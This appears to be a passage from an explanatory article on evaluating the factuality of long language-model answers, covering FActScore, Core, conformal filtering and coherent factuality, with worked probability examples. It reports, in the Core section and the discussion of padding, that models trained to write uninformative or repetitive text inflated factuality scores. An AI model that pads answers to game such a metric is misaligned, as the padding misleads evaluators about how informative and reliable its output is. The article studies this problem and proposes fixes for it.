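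Dragonevskiy extends the theorem to chains of reasoning by a model whose credences are slightly incoherent. Each step raises the upper bound on uncertainty by the uncertainty of any new premises plus an allowance for incoherence. If the starting claim has an uncertainty of 0.05, and each of ten steps adds a premise with an uncertainty of 0.02 and an allowance of 0.005, the final claim's uncertainty is at most 0.30.

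### Claims that come free with others

Suppose a system's credences in "Paris", "France" and "Europe" are 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90. "Paris" entails the other two claims, so the probability that all three are true is 0.50. Multiplying the credences as if the claims were independent would give 0.34. Adding the uncertainties gives 0.85, which guarantees only that the probability is at least 0.15, because the sum includes 0.25 and 0.10 for the two claims that "Paris" already entails.

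The average credence is 0.72, which is also the expected share of true claims. An answer of "Paris" alone has an expected share of 0.50. The longer answer therefore gets a better score per claim without giving any more information, and adding "somewhere" raises the score again to 0.79. Such padding raises the score whenever the added claim has a higher credence than the current average, but it never changes the probability that the whole answer is true.

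Scoring claims separately can also miss a contradiction. Suppose a biography makes 20 claims, including "born in Paris" near the beginning and "born in Cairo" near the end. If the other 18 are true and the person was born in Paris, the biography scores 95%. One whose only error was a wrong date would get the same score, although a reader could spot the contradiction in the first biography without looking anything up.

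### Scoring by splitting

The usual way to grade a long answer is to score each claim separately. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) breaks an answer into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checks each fact against a source such as Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts that the source supports. Splitting is useful because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

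FActScore asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. Human annotators corrected an automatically generated list of the facts in each biography, and other annotators checked those facts.

| System | Facts per answer | Answered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 26.3 | 99.5% | 42.5% |
| ChatGPT | 34.7 | 85.8% | 58.3% |
| PerplexityAI, with web search | 40.8 | 90.7% | 71.5% |

These systems are old, but the method is still in use. *OpenFActScore* (2025) uses the same two steps and still assumes that every fact is equally important. This assumption makes padding possible, because "Paris" and "Europe" each count as one fact. The score also excludes questions that a system declines to answer, and as Min and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't penalise an answer for leaving facts out.

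Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Core* how easily a model can exploit this. They trained two models to write biographies that were either uninformative or repetitive. Mistral, a model with 7 billion parameters, scored 54.0% with its normal biographies and 83.0% with uninformative ones. The much weaker GPT-2 scored 82.2% with uninformative ones.

Their repair, Core, selects which claims to check. It never selects two claims if one entails the other, and among the selections this rule allows, it chooses the one with the greatest total weight. A claim's weight is minus the log of its probability given only trivial facts, such as that the subject exists and is a person. This is the same idea as Carnap and Bar-Hillel's inf. If the four cities are equally probable, "Paris" has a weight of 2 bits, and Core would keep it and drop "France" and "Europe". If all claims had equal weight,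 Core might keep "Europe" instead.

| Biographies | Score without Core | Score with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, uninformative | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, uninformative | 82.2% | 0.7% |

Core removes most of the reward for padding and has only a small effect on normal biographies. However, the experiments tested whether scores moved in the right direction, not whether they agreed with human judgements of the answers. Core also gives no partial credit. If the person was born in Paris, "Lyon, France" scores zero, the same as "Cairo, Egypt", because "Lyon" entails "France" and Core checks only "Lyon".

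Core catches some contradictions. If "The coin lands heads and tails" is split into "heads" and "tails", one part is true and the score is 50%. Core keeps the original claim instead. In Carnap and Bar-Hillel's theory, a contradiction paradoxically carries unlimited information, so it outweighs its two parts together. The grader therefore checks the contradiction as a whole, and the score is 0. But Core can do this only if the combined claim is on the list. When "born in Paris" and "born in Cairo" appear in different sentences, neither entails the other, so Core can keep both.

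### Removing claims until the rest is right

In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) proposed improving an answer by making it less specific until the probability that it is entirely correct reaches a level the user chooses. In their opening example, the question is where Abraham Lincoln was born. The correct answer is Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky, and any answer that this entails also counts as correct.

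For longer answers, the method removes claims:

1. Split the answer into claims and give each one a confidence score. The best method tested was to sample five other answers and count how many contain the claim.
2. Do the same for a set of calibration questions, and have people label the claims true or false.
3. For each calibration question, find how high a threshold must be to remove every false claim.
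4. Put these thresholds in order and choose one far enough up the list for the desired guarantee.
5. Remove every claim in the new answer that scores below the chosen threshold.

With 25 calibration questions and a target of 80%, the method uses the 21st lowest threshold. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, the threshold it needs is equally likely to fall in any of 26 positions. The probability that it is no higher than the 21st is therefore 21/26, or about 0.81.

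This avoids the problem with multiplying credences. The calibration directly measures how often all the remaining claims are true, so it doesn't require knowing whether they are independent.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three sets. Only about a quarter of its biographies were free of false claims. They had to remove around half the claims to raise that share to about 80%. Correctness rose by about 15 percentage points when they removed about a quarter of the claims from answers to general questions, and by about the same amount when they removed about a tenth from answers to mathematics problems.

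This guarantee, like the one for vaguer answers, holds only on average across questions. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* reports that filtered answers about under-represented subjects were correct substantially less often.

A weaker version of the guarantee requires only a chosen share of the remaining claims to be true. Mohri and Hashimoto found that this had little benefit. It would also bring back the padding problem, because a model could reach the required share by adding the claims "Europe" and "somewhere".

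### Keeping the steps that others need

Removing claims from an answer one at a time can ruin its argument. In the usual proof that √2 is irrational, "p² is even" follows from "p² = 2q²". *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) points out that "p² is even" is valid only if the answer keeps that equation.

Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, therefore require every remaining step to follow from the question, accepted background knowledge and the steps before it. They call this "coherent factuality", which is unrelated to coherent credences. GPT-4o draws a graph with arrows from each step to the steps that depend on it. The filter removes steps that seem too risky, then removes any step that depends on a removed one. Calibration works much as before, but it now tests whether the remaining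 steps meet this requirement.

On competition mathematics problems, 90% of the filtered answers met this stricter standard, and the filter kept close to 80% of the claims. The original filter, which ignores dependencies, fell short of its target under that standard.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues also asked the model to complete the filtered answers. Without filtering, its error rate was 28%. With a target of 95%, the error rate fell to 10% with the new filter and 26% with the original filter. With a target of 85%, it was 14% with the new filter and 19% with the original.

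An answer can pass the filter and contain no errors but still not solve the problem. At the 90% target, only 64% of the error-free answers contained the correct final result, the same share as with the original filter.

*Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) applies the same kind of graph to scientific text. Biographies are harder to graph. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried, the results were nonsensical and contained loops, which they attribute to the lack of any natural order among the facts. But biographies contain some dependencies. Min and colleagues found facts that were irrelevant because they built on earlier, unsupported ones.

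Nested claims need different treatment from steps in a proof. When a filter removes a premise, it usually has to remove the steps that depend on it. "France" follows from "Paris", but it can be true even if "Paris" is false, and it has a higher credence. If a graph treated "Paris" as the basis for "France", a filter that removed "Paris" would also remove "France", which might have been safe to keep.

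### Replacing a claim with a coarser one

Removing claims can also discard more information than necessary. GPT-4 wrote that the journalist Michael Valpy was born on 30 July 1942 in Toronto, and Mohri and Hashimoto's filter removed the date and place entirely. It might have been safe to keep a decade or a country. Jiang and colleagues note in their 2025 work on vaguer answers that if an answer has only one claim, removing it leaves no answer. They report that their model for rewriting claims less specifically also made long answers more factual.

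Ellinger and Groh describe two methods from 2026, one by Goren and colleagues and one by Huang and colleagues. Both split a long answer into claims and replace each claim that has too little support with a less specific one.

Suppose a biography contains a birthplace and nine other claims, all independent, and each of the nine has a credence of 0.98. In the last column, the four cities have equal weights.

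| Birthplace given as | All claims true | Average credence | Information about the birthplace (inf) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.42 | 0.93 | 2 bits |
| France | 0.63 | 0.96 | 1 bit |
| Europe | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.415 bits |
| Not given | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0 bits |

Someone who wants the whole answer to be true with probability at least 0.75 can keep "Europe". Replacing a claim with a coarser one is always at least as risky as deleting it, so it makes sense only if the remaining detail is worth the risk. The average credence hardly changes across the rows, although the chance of a fully correct answer doubles.

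### What to report for a long answer

The share of claims likely to be true is useful to a reader who wants a few facts from a long answer. It should count only distinct, informative claims, or padding will inflate it. Even then, it can be the same for 20 independent claims as for 20 that must be either all true or all false.

The probability that every claim in an answer is true is useful to someone who will rely on the whole answer, such as an editor about to publish a biography. Adding a claim that the others entail does not change this probability, and any contradiction reduces it to zero. But it falls as answers get longer. Twenty independent claims, each with a 0.95 probability of being true, have a 0.36 probability of all being true. For forty such claims the probability is 0.13, even though each claim is just as reliable. Maximising this probability would favour answers with very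 little content, so evaluators need to report it alongside a measure of how much information the answer contains.

The average credence in an answer's details and the probability that the whole answer is true don't show which claim to check first. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.95 that it is describing the right person. If it is the right person, each of 20 details is independently true with a probability of 0.97. If it is the wrong person, all 20 are wrong. The average credence in a detail is then 0.92, and the whole answer is true with a probability of 0.52. The expected number of errors is 1.57, and the possibility of having the wrong person accounts for 1.00 of these. Confirming the person's identity would therefore remove almost two thirds of the expected errors.

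An honest summary would give that claim its own figure: "I am 95% sure that this is the right person. If it is, each detail has about a 3% chance of being wrong." If the details are independent, a reader can calculate both the average and the whole-answer probability from these numbers. If they are not, the model has to report the whole-answer probability separately. People can test that figure too, by checking whether about half of the answers rated 0.52 are free of errors.
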